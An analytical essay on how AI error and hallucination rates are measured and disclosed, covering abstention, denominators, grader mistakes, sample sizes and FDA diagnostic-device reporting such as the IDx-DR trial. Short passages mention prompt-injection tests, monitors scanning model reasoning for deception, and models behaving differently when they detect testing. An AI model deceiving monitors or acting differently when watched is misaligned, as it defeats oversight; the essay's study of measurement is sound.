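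The same benchmark also publishes hallucinations per task, but this figure leaves out tasks that the agent abandoned or failed to finish within the allowed number of steps. An agent that gave up on the hardest tasks could therefore have a lower figure than one that attempted them all. Publishing the share of completed tasks next to it would help users notice this, just as an answer rate does for the error rate when answering. The hallucination check also covers only statements about the case documents, not citations to case law, so an agent would not lose points under it for inventing a court ruling.

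Another of the company's tests, AA-AnalystAgent, measures consistency. An agent answers each of 80 data-analysis questions five times and passes a question only if all five answers are right. The company's reason is that an analyst agent is useful only if people can rely on its answers without rechecking them. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would pass only 59% of the questions, while one that always succeeded on the same 90% of questions and always failed on the rest would pass 90%. Both would have the same ordinary accuracy, but the second would be easier to work with because its users could learn which questions not to give it. The score doesn't distinguish a wrong figure from a failure to answer, however, so it would need an abstention count as well.

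### How many outputs someone has to check

Even a well-chosen rate means little if it is measured on too few outputs. This matters most for the best models, because measuring rarer errors requires checking more outputs.

Suppose a model's true error rate is p and a tester checks n randomly chosen outputs. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − p) to the power n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the tester needs a sample large enough that a model with rate p would pass without an error no more than 5% of the time. That requires

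n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

| Claimed error rate | Outputs to check, if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

Answering all 3,000 questions on AA-Omniscience without an error would therefore support, at most, a claim that a model makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 answers.

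Pieces Technologies, the Dallas company that settled with Texas, advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. To support that figure, the company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. If it found one, it would need to check about 474,000 in total. Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take a physician about 14 years of full-time work.

An AI checker can do the work faster, but its mistakes limit what the test can establish. If it catches only half of the severe errors, the sample has to double to 600,000. If the model's true error rate is 1 in 100,000 and the checker wrongly marks 1 answer in 1,000 as false, there would be about a hundred times as many false alarms as real errors. People would have to review every flagged answer and sample the unflagged ones to find what the checker had missed.

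Breaking results down by subject makes the samples even smaller. AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, or about 71 questions per topic if they are evenly spread. For a model that is wrong 22% of the time, the margin of error on a single topic would be about 10 percentage points. Harvey LAB-AA has only five tasks in each area of law. A regulator that wants figures for each use therefore has to require a large enough sample for each one, instead of dividing up a general test.

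These numbers mean that a published rate needs the number of outputs next to it. They don't make disclosure impractical, since few models are anywhere near one error in 100,000 on hard factual questions.

### The smallest useful set of figures

A regulator could leave out accuracy, the error share of misses and any net score, since readers can calculate all of them from the counts. Calibration error and the Brier score are too easy to misread alone, and a product that displays or acts on confidence would do better to publish its curve of error against answer rate. What remains is four counts from one set of outputs:

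- correct answers
- wrong answers with a hedge or low stated confidence
- wrong answers without one
- abstentions

Partly correct answers would need a fifth count or a rule that assigns them to one of the other four. The developer would also have to disclose the questions, instructions and search access used to produce the counts, and say whether it counted answers, documents or tasks.

The disclosure for a drug-dose tool could fit in a few lines. In an invented example, a supplier draws 3,000 questions at random from those hospital staff have asked and runs the tool with its database connected. The tool abstains on 300, answers 2,646 correctly and answers 54 wrongly, 40 of them without expressing doubt. Its error rate when answering is 2%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point, and staff get a confident wrong answer to about 1.3% of their questions. The tool gives about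 49 right answers for each wrong one, so using its answers unchecked is worthwhile only if a wrong dose does less than about 49 times as much harm as a right one does good. Many hospitals would judge the harm to be greater than that and keep having a pharmacist check the answers.

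## How a reported rate can improve while the model does not

Suppose the supplier of that drug-dose tool reports an error rate of 2% this year and 1% next year. The new figure could be accurate whether the tool improved or the supplier trained it to decline more questions, counted sentences instead of answers, tested it on more common drugs, or changed the grader.

Developers make many of these choices in good faith, because somebody has to decide what to count. A team can also drift, without noticing, towards the option that makes its model look better. Outsiders can rarely tell either case from deliberate manipulation, so a rule that fixes the choice in advance will probably do more good than one that punishes bad motives.

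### Answering fewer questions

The easiest way to make fewer errors is to abstain more. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), did this on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Jackson and colleagues designed. In September 2026, errors made up just 1% of its misses, and the next lowest share on the benchmark was 12%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had explained in May that the model declines most questions and that its net score of −1 was "earned by abstaining". If the 1% and the −1 describe the same setup, the model got at most about 1% of the questions right.

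MiniCPM5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from the same series, is a more awkward case because it does answer a fair number of questions. It attempted 29% of them and got 8% of the total right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 22% wrongly and abstained on the rest, which looks far better than GPT-6 Astra's 51% error rate on the same measure. But about 70% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with roughly 23% of Astra's.

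More abstention can still be a real improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking was right on 55% of SimpleQA questions and wrong on 40%, while the older o3 was right on 54% and wrong on 46%. Nearly all of the six-point fall in errors came from more frequent abstention, and accuracy did not fall.

The error rate when answering helps distinguish a model that withholds its wrong answers from one that just answers less often. Suppose the example model, which gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, starts abstaining at random on half the questions it had been answering. Its overall error rate halves to 12.5%, and its error share of misses falls from 62.5% to 18%. Its error rate when answering stays at 29%, because the model is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

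A model can lower its reported error rate by answering only easy questions, just as a surgeon can lower a published death rate by turning away the sickest patients. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark, notes that measuring accuracy only on attempted questions encourages abstention, while measuring it on all questions encourages guessing. It reports both measures, along with the share of questions not attempted. A disclosure rule could likewise require developers to publish the share of questions the model answered alongside any error rate.

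### Choosing the denominator

Developers can also leave the answers alone and change the formula. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, tested 13 models on a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Their results for three of the models produce these rates:

| Model | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering | Error share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 44.1% | 98% |
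| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 46.2% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.3% | 45.9% | 20% |

Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate on the other two measures. Google and Anthropic could each have truthfully advertised the lowest "hallucination rate" in the study. A rule that specified the formula would prevent this.

### Errors per claim and errors per response

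For longer answers, a developer also has to choose whether to count errors per claim or per response. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports both the share of claims that contain a factual error and the share of responses that contain at least one major error. Lyubimova, writing for AIgazine, reads these rates from the card's charts as 0.8% and 5.8%. The gap is about what one would expect if each response contained seven or eight claims and the errors were independent.

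The text of that section gives just one hallucination rate, below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including law and tax. This is almost certainly a share of claims, given how many responses contained a major error overall. But the sentence omits the unit, so a lawyer could easily take it to mean that fewer than one answer in a hundred contains a mistake.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, gives both rates for four models.

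| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking cut o3's errors by 65% on one measure and by 78% on another. The last column helps in judging these figures. Part of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o in errors per response may come from making fewer claims.

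Four months later, the GPT-5.2 card gave new figures for GPT-5 Thinking. On Lyubimova's reading, the model's errors per claim had dropped from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of its responses with a major error had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI notes generally that older models' figures may vary slightly, but that doesn't explain changes this large in opposite directions. A new set of prompts or a new way of splitting responses into claims might explain them.

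Padding responses with obvious truths lowers the error rate per claim. If a response makes five claims and one is wrong, its error rate is 20%. Adding fifteen obvious truths lowers the rate to 5%, but the reader still gets the same false statement. Making fewer claims lowers the share of responses that contain an error, because each response has fewer chances to include one. A rule could therefore require developers to disclose both rates and the average number of claims per response.

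OpenAI already corrects for length in HealthBench. Graders award points for each checklist item a response covers, so longer responses can score higher without being more useful. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI leaves the score of a 2,000-character response unchanged and deducts points from longer ones. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, the deduction is 1.47 points for each additional 500 characters. GPT-5.5's responses averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

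Adjusting scores for length favors shorter responses, which can change the ranking. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trails by 56.5 to 58.3 after it. An adjustment that helps the company's newest model deserves some suspicion, but OpenAI publishes the adjusted score, the raw score and the average length together, so readers can undo it.

### Easier questions, and search

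A test becomes easier when its designers add questions that every model can answer. Haas and colleagues made a test harder by removing 73 questions. The leading models they used as a filter had answered nearly all of these correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines overall accuracy with accuracy on the questions it attempted, fell from 58.4 to 55.6. A developer that put the 73 questions back would raise the score by almost three points without changing the model.

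The choice of questions can also unintentionally favour one model over another. When several questions were similar, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original SimpleQA, and two newer Claude models scored about 4 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point higher. The researchers work at Google, but their filter included an older Google model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also led on the original set.

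A developer can also choose a different test. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) reports that in June GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not get right, compared with 28% for GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. The hallucination section of OpenAI's Astra card, published that September, uses only conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged. A rule could let OpenAI keep that test, which has its own merits, and also require a common one.

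Search makes an even larger difference. No model that Haas and colleagues tested got more than 55.3% of the questions right from memory, but performance was nearly perfect with tools such as search. The rates of error-free answers in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) imply that GPT-5.2 made errors in 6.1% of answers with search and 12.0% without. The announcement's headline claim, that responses with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1, is for responses with search. Without search, the reduction was about 5.5%.

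Even these figures differ between sources. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites Mashable's report that OpenAI's documentation gave GPT-5.2 an average rate of 10.9% without browsing, not 12.0%. Both sources imply 12.7% for GPT-5.1, so the relative improvement was either 5.5% or 14%. A small difference in setup could explain this, but buyers cannot tell which figure applies to them.

Testing with search is reasonable for a product that searches by default, as ChatGPT does, but many companies that build on OpenAI's models don't turn search on. The rule should require results with and without search, or at least the result that matches the product being sold.

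### The best setting and the best run

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 for that announcement at the maximum reasoning effort, which makes a model work longer before it answers. OpenAI disclosed the setting in a note and added that results in its research environment might differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. Users on a faster setting may see a higher error rate than the published one.

GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The fast model, gpt-5-main, made a major error in 11.6% of responses, and the reasoning model did so in 4.8%. If the router had sent a hypothetical 80% of questions to the fast model, users would have seen major errors in about 10% of responses. A single rate for "GPT-5" should reflect how often the product uses each model, or at least its default setting.

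The instructions given to a model also affect its reported rate. In one of the GPT-5.2 card's tests, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, so the model could only invent an answer or say that the image was missing. GPT-5.2 invented answers 54% of the time when it could respond in any format and 88.8% when it was told to use a strict one, such as a single whole number. GPT-5.1 did so about 34% of the time in both cases. A hospital form that accepts only a number could prevent a model from abstaining where it had abstained in the developer's free-text test, so tests should use the same formats as the product.

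A reported rate can also improve by chance if a developer repeats a test and publishes the best result. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of responses and each test run uses 500 newly drawn conversations. The results will have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and the lowest of five results will be about 3.9% on average. A developer that stops testing when it likes the result gets some of the same benefit, possibly without meaning to. After a revision like the one to GPT-6 Astra's rate, outsiders can't tell whether either has happened. A rule could require developers to fix the number of runs in advance and publish the average.

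### Vague answers and mistaken graders

A model can avoid being marked wrong by giving a less precise answer. In the grading instructions that Haas and colleagues published, the correct answer to one question is 120,000, with a small margin allowed. "100k" is marked wrong, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer. A nurse who read "around 100 mg" when the correct dose was 120 mg, however, would think the tool had answered.

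If the example model added "around" to five of its 25 wrong answers, users would still get the same five wrong numbers. But if the grader followed this rule, the model's overall error rate would fall from 25% to 20%, and its error share of misses would fall from 62.5% to 50%.

Haas and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it lists several possible answers without settling on one, so a model can't score a right answer by naming every candidate. But the model also avoids being marked wrong, so the rule protects accuracy figures better than error rates. A request for clarification can also hide an error, since the model may answer wrongly once it receives the missing detail. Regulators could require developers to count vague answers separately and to continue the conversation after a request for clarification.

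The grader's own mistakes can move the rate in either direction. If a model's true error rate is p, and the grader misses a share m of the errors and wrongly flags a share f of the correct outputs, the reported rate is

p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If a model's true error rate is 5%, a grader that misses 40% of errors and raises no false alarms will produce a reported rate of 3%. A grader that catches every error but also flags 2% of correct outputs will produce a rate of 6.9%. Replacing the second grader with the first would more than halve the published rate with no change in the model.

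OpenAI checked the grader for its GPT-5 tests by having people judge the same claims, and the two agreed 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, but 75% is low. If only 5% of claims are wrong, a grader that approves every claim will agree with accurate human judges 95% of the time. The GPT-5 system card doesn't describe the sample, so OpenAI may have checked unusually difficult claims. Otherwise, the grader and the people disagreed far more often than the models made errors.

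People also tend to check the results that look bad. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI examined the failures behind a poor result on a safety test with images, found that the grader had wrongly flagged some responses, and left the fix for a later version. This habit biases error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses contain errors, and the grader catches 40 of them but also flags 19 correct responses, for a reported rate of 5.9%. If staff review only the flagged responses and clear the 19, the rate falls to 4%, below the true 5%, because nobody looked for the ten errors the grader missed.

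Reviewers should therefore check random samples of both passed and failed responses, and developers should publish how often the grader was wrong in each group. Haas and colleagues looked for doubtful marks by grading each response ten times and reading the ones whose marks varied most. *The FACTS Leaderboard* lets its grader answer "unknown" when it can't tell whether a response matches the reference. This is more honest than a forced guess if the number of unknowns appears beside the error rate.

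### Training on the test

A model can do well on a test because it was trained on very similar material. The GPT-5.2 card includes two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or another source that the model reads. Both tests used portions of the data set that OpenAI had trained on. On one of them, the fast version scored 99.7%, up from 57.5% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI warned that these results don't show how the model would handle new kinds of attack. In some later tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data.

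Factual questions are even easier to practise, since a model can memorise the answers. *MiniCPM5-1B*, the small model's card, lists TriviaQA and NQ-Open among the model's training data, and researchers also use both sets as tests. This may be legitimate, because such sets usually include separate training questions. Still, a good score on TriviaQA would be weaker evidence of general reliability for this model than for one that had never trained on it.

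Memorising the answers to the 600 AA-Omniscience questions that were public in 2025 could remove all of a model's errors on those questions, but only about a tenth of its errors on the full set of 6,000. A gap between public and private results is therefore a useful warning sign of memorisation, though AA-Omniscience has shown almost no gap so far. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

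### What the remedies cost

Publishing the answer rate and the raw counts takes almost no extra work, since the developer already has them. Readers can use them to detect excessive abstention or a denominator that makes the rate look better, but not easy questions or a lenient grader. To check for those, outsiders need the individual responses and their grades, which a developer can release for test questions but often can't release for private conversations.

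Fixed definitions take more work, because a regulator has to settle the formula, the unit and the treatment of vague answers for many kinds of product. The test questions should not stay fixed for long. HealthBench was little more than a year old when OpenAI said it was nearing the point where differences between leading models were mostly noise. Whenever a test changes, a regulator could require developers to run the old and new models on both versions, so readers can tell whether the model improved or the test got easier.

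Unpublished questions are the best protection against memorised answers, but outsiders can't correct questions they can't see. Haas and colleagues could repair SimpleQA because OpenAI had released it. When they checked 1,218 of its questions against other sources, they dropped 145, about one in eight, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. An official unpublished set would need its own reviewers. It would also need new questions regularly, because testing a model through its developer's online service gives the developer the questions.

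Outside testers can cheaply rerun a test made up of short questions. Models generate text in small pieces called tokens, and at GPT-5.2's launch price of $14 per million output tokens, 3,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $84. Having people check the grader would cost far more. The tester should use an ordinary customer account so that the developer can't supply a specially prepared version of the model. A rerun can confirm a score only if the tester has access to the same test, which rules out scores based on conversations that only the developer holds.

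Samples of real use come closest to showing what a hospital or patient wants to know. Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI used automated monitors to look for deception, including invented facts and citations, in large samples of ChatGPT traffic. The monitors flagged 1.6% of the real traffic and 5.4% of a set chosen to provoke deception. But they read the model's reasoning, where an error made without deception would leave no trace. Someone measuring error rates would have to check the facts without ready-made reference answers, and would need access to conversations that may include medical details.

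The error rate also depends on what users ask. If nurses come to trust a tool and start asking it harder questions, its error rate can rise even as the tool improves, and a supplier whose customers ask simple questions will look better than one that serves a specialist clinic. Regulators could require a sample of real use from each supplier and have an independent body test every tool on the same unpublished questions. If a supplier's own reported rate halved while its result on the common questions stayed the same, an auditor would have good reason to examine its sample and its grader.

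## How medical device regulation handles error rates and missing results

Makers of diagnostic tests faced the same choices about what to count long before chatbots existed. When a blood test comes back unclear or a photograph is too blurred to read, somebody has to decide whether that case counts against the test. The US FDA, which reviews many diagnostic devices before they go on sale, has advised companies on this question for almost twenty years.

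### What a manufacturer has to show

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. A test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so each figure means little without the other.

How much evidence a company needs depends on its route to market. Most AI devices go through 510(k), a process in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This often requires no new clinical study. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA writes rules for that type of device as it authorises the first one. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical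 Devices for Clinical Use* that, of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list up to August 2024, 877 had used 510(k), 22 De Novo and two premarket approval.

The public can learn about a device's performance from its labelling and from the FDA's databases. The labelling typically summarises the company's testing, and the databases summarise why the FDA allowed the device to be sold, according to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For laboratory tests, a federal rule calls for the label to include performance characteristics such as accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity, where appropriate.

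After the sale, manufacturers must tell the FDA if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. These reports go into a public database called MAUDE, along with voluntary reports from health professionals. The reports can reveal a dangerous fault, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody records how often each device was used without trouble. Ordinary errors may never reach the database. A test with a sensitivity of 87% will miss 13 in every 100 people with the disease while working as its label describes, and a patient it wrongly clears may not find out for years.

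### Unclear results and selective rechecking

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers tests meant to answer yes or no. In it, the FDA warns companies that discarding unclear, or "equivocal", results will probably bias their performance figures.

Suppose 100 people have a disease, and a test flags 80, clears 10 and gives no clear result for the other 10. If the company drops the unclear cases, it can report a sensitivity of 80 out of 90, or 89%, even though the test found the disease in only 80 of the 100 people who had it. Publishing a chatbot's error rate on the questions it answers, without the share it answers, overstates performance in the same way. The overstatement grows when the unclear cases are also the difficult ones, and the guidance separately warns that leaving out difficult patients makes results look too good.

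One option the FDA offers is to calculate the figures twice, once counting every unclear result as positive and once as negative. It also asks companies to report how many results were unclear among people with and without the condition, and how many people they planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. Companies should give each rate as a fraction as well as a percentage, such as 490/500 and 98.0%, with a 95% confidence interval. Readers can then see how large the study was and recalculate the rates.

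The guidance also addresses a problem that affects the grading of chatbots, where staff recheck only the marks that look wrong. In the FDA's example, a company compares a new test with an older, imperfect one on 220 people, and the two agree on 211, or 95.9%. The company then uses a more reliable method to recheck the nine people on whom the tests disagreed. The new test was right about eight of them, so the company corrects the older test's results and reports agreement on 219 people, or 99.5%. But it doesn't recheck the 211 people on whom the tests agreed. Both tests were wrong about seven of those, so the new test was right about only 212 people, or 96.4%. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would have raised the apparent agreement, because this kind of rechecking can only turn disagreements into agreements.

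The FDA reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, meaning the best available way to establish whether the condition is present. A company that compares its test with anything weaker should report "percent agreement". By the same logic, an AI developer that checks its model only against another model would report how often the two agreed rather than accuracy.

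All of this is advice. The guidance describes itself as nonbinding, and a company can use another method that satisfies the law.

### IDx-DR, an eye test that can decline to answer

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR looks for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. It gives one of three outputs: more than mild disease detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images.

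The evidence came from a trial at ten primary care sites. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial in enough detail for a reader to recalculate the results. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for IDx-DR. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and a scan of the retina. Expert readers graded these without seeing the system's output, and their grades were the reference standard.

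Of the 900 people who enrolled, 892 completed the procedures. Forty of them had no usable expert grading, and IDx-DR could not give a result for another 33. That left 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR found 173 of these, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The paper's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, correct for recruiting extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 people with an expert grading, an answer rate of 96.1%, which the paper reports as "imageability".

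The experts also graded the 33 people whose images IDx-DR couldn't read, and found that ten of them had the disease. The table applies the FDA's two methods to those counts.

| Treatment of the 33 people with no result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the main analysis | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as disease detected | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
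| Counted as disease not detected | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |

If each missing result counts as a failure to find the disease, sensitivity falls by about four percentage points to 83.2%. That is below the 85% target set before the trial. However, the target applied only to people with valid results, and the margin of error is about five points either way.

Which row applies depends on what clinics do with patients who get no result. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reposted online as *IDx-DR*, includes an instruction to retest these patients or refer them to an eye specialist immediately. If clinics always do this, the second row applies. All ten patients who have the disease but got no result are then examined, but so are 23 healthy people. If clinics let patients without a result go home, the third row applies. Similarly, a chatbot's "I don't know" is fairly safe if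 a nurse then calls a pharmacist, but much less safe if the nurse guesses.

The 40 people without an expert grading are harder to account for because nobody knows which of them had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would be 80.7% in the worst case, where IDx-DR was wrong about all 40.

The 73 people left out of the analysis differed from those included. Clouded lenses, or lenses that could not be graded, affected 48% of those left out and 10% of those included. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those included. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else, using the paper's counts, shows a gap that would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The 73 include the 40 people with no expert grading, so these figures don't show whom the software itself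 failed to read. A breakdown of abstentions by group would provide that information.

The 96.1% figure also depends on repeated attempts. Only 65% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt. Some needed as many as five retries, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. A busy clinic that gave up sooner would get fewer results from the same software.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by novices, and less carefully selected patients.

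Reporting a separate error rate for each answer also helped. IDx-DR was wrong about 90 of the 819 people, or 11%, but it was wrong 4% of the time when it reported no disease and 27% of the time when it reported disease. The second figure depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. If 10% of patients had the disease, instead of the trial's 24%, slightly more than half of the positive results would be false with the same sensitivity and specificity.

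When it authorised IDx-DR, the FDA wrote rules for later products of the same type. Their makers must evaluate sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results. The label must summarise performance "for each output, with confidence intervals". The rules don't mention imageability, but the makers of two later rivals reported it anyway. Innolitics lists imageability of at least 96.5% for EyeArt, authorised in 2020, and 99.1% for AEYE-DS. The AEYE-DS summary also shows that the system missed its specificity target when it used two images per eye, which a company might well leave out of its advertising. The three products' trials involved different patients, so small differences between them prove little, but a clinic can at least compare the same kinds of figure.

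Even here, missing results were counted less carefully than errors. The FDA's summary gives the number of people without an IDx-DR result as 33 in one place and 38 in another. Using 38 would lower imageability from 96.1% to 95.6%. AAFP's *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review for family doctors, describes the trial as a study of "819 adults" and leaves out the other 73 participants.

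### How much performance data the public can see

IDx-DR is unusually well documented. Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices, of which 505 had a publicly reported clinical study, 218 had summaries stating that no clinical study had been done, and 180 had no information either way. Of the 505 with a study, only 183 had a published sensitivity and 176 a published specificity.

Reporting is slightly better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. Sensitivity was available for 54 of them, or 32%, compared with 20% of Windecker's full list. Both sensitivity and specificity were available for 49, or 29%. The paper's discussion section wrongly gives this second figure as less than one-fifth. The two teams extracted their data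 separately, so some of the apparent improvement may come from differences in their methods.

These shares overstate the problem somewhat, because not every AI device makes a yes-or-no diagnosis. Software that sharpens a scan or measures an organ has no sensitivity to report. In *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute argue that critics infer weak testing from thin public summaries, when the company may have tested the device thoroughly and the FDA may have seen the results. Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that Diab and Lotter have themselves developed FDA-cleared devices. They therefore have firsthand knowledge of the process and some stake in its reputation.

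Their distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a hospital choosing between two products. Even if the FDA has seen good results, a hospital that hasn't seen them can't compare the products. A law that required developers to report chatbot error rates only to a regulator would have the same weakness.

The gap is also not closing fast enough to keep up with the number of products. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by October 15, 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, or about 1,195 without repeated clearances of the same product. Evidence that devices help patients is much rarer than evidence of accuracy. The main result of a study of devices authorised up to December 2025 is also its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. In radiology, where most of these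 devices are used, 3 of 1,059 had a registered prospective trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 2.6% of those with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those with no information. Much of this difference may come from the kind of product, since devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such factors, the team estimated that missing information about a study was associated with a risk of recall about 39% higher, but the uncertainty range runs from a 16% reduction to a rate three and a half times as high. This is weak evidence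 that studies prevent recalls, and even weaker evidence that publishing them does.

### FDA guidance, health-record software and EU summaries

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that covers products from design to monitoring after sale. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, the guidance keeps barriers to initial approval low but calls for more afterwards, including performance tracking and measures of uncertainty. The guidance treats transparency as an "important factor" rather than a requirement.

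In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles on transparency for AI medical devices. In May 2026, the FDA finalised guidance on human factors, meaning how people use and misuse a device. Its web page on measuring the uncertainty of AI outputs, the closest match to a chatbot's confidence, describes research and is not guidance, according to *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026).

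Another US rule came closer to a general disclosure mandate. HTI-1, which the Department of Health and Human Services finalized in December 2023, applies to developers of certified health-record software. If their software includes a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, they must give users 31 items of information about the tool. These include how valid its predictions were on test data from the same source as the training data, and on outside data if anyone has checked. If nobody has, the software must show that the information is missing, so hospitals can tell which tools haven't been tested on outside data. But the rule doesn't specify which measure of validity to use, and the information goes to the software's users, not the public.

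In December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut the certification rules for health software. Without the requirements, a hospital that wanted validation results would have to negotiate for them in its contract, which a large hospital network could do more easily than a small clinic.

The EU requires public summaries of safety and clinical performance mainly for implants and the highest-risk devices, with a parallel requirement for higher-risk laboratory tests. Most diagnostic software falls into the middle risk classes and needs no such summary. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* criticizes EUDAMED, the EU's device database, for publishing the main safety and performance information for only certain devices. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*,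 a review of reform proposals, includes a call to make more of the database public.

Without such a duty, companies vary widely in what they publish. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products on topics such as training data, testing and known limits. The highest-scoring product, Vara, got 60.9% of the available points, and the lowest, SenseCare Lung, got 6.4%.

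### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The FDA's method of accounting for test results would work for chatbots with almost no change. A developer could report how many questions it planned, asked, graded and left out. It could also report which questions the model declined, since a test set already contains the right answers. If a drug-dose tool abstained on 300 of 3,000 questions, and 200 of those were about children, a hospital would want to know that before using it on a children's ward. The instruction to retest or refer would also carry over. A supplier could state what its product does after an abstention, such as passing the question to a pharmacist.

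Other parts depend on things that a general-purpose model lacks. IDx-DR is intended for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and for use with one model of camera. This narrow use determines whom to test and under what conditions. A general chatbot has no equivalent population, so a regulator would have to choose the test questions itself.

A reference standard is also harder to find for chatbot answers than for diagnostic tests. Official prescribing information provides one for drug doses, and many legal and technical facts have one too. When a diagnostic test has none, the FDA suggests that an expert panel might construct one before the study begins. A panel could do the same for common health questions with disputed answers, but not for everything people ask a chatbot.

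Because devices need approval before sale, the FDA can keep a product off the market until the company supplies the data. A disclosure mandate alone would not give a regulator that power. But the FDA's power has not by itself made the data public, as the missing sensitivity figures show. The eye-screening products are comparable largely because the rules for that type of device specify which figures companies must measure and put on the label. A disclosure mandate for AI developers could also specify which figures to measure and publish, without requiring approval.

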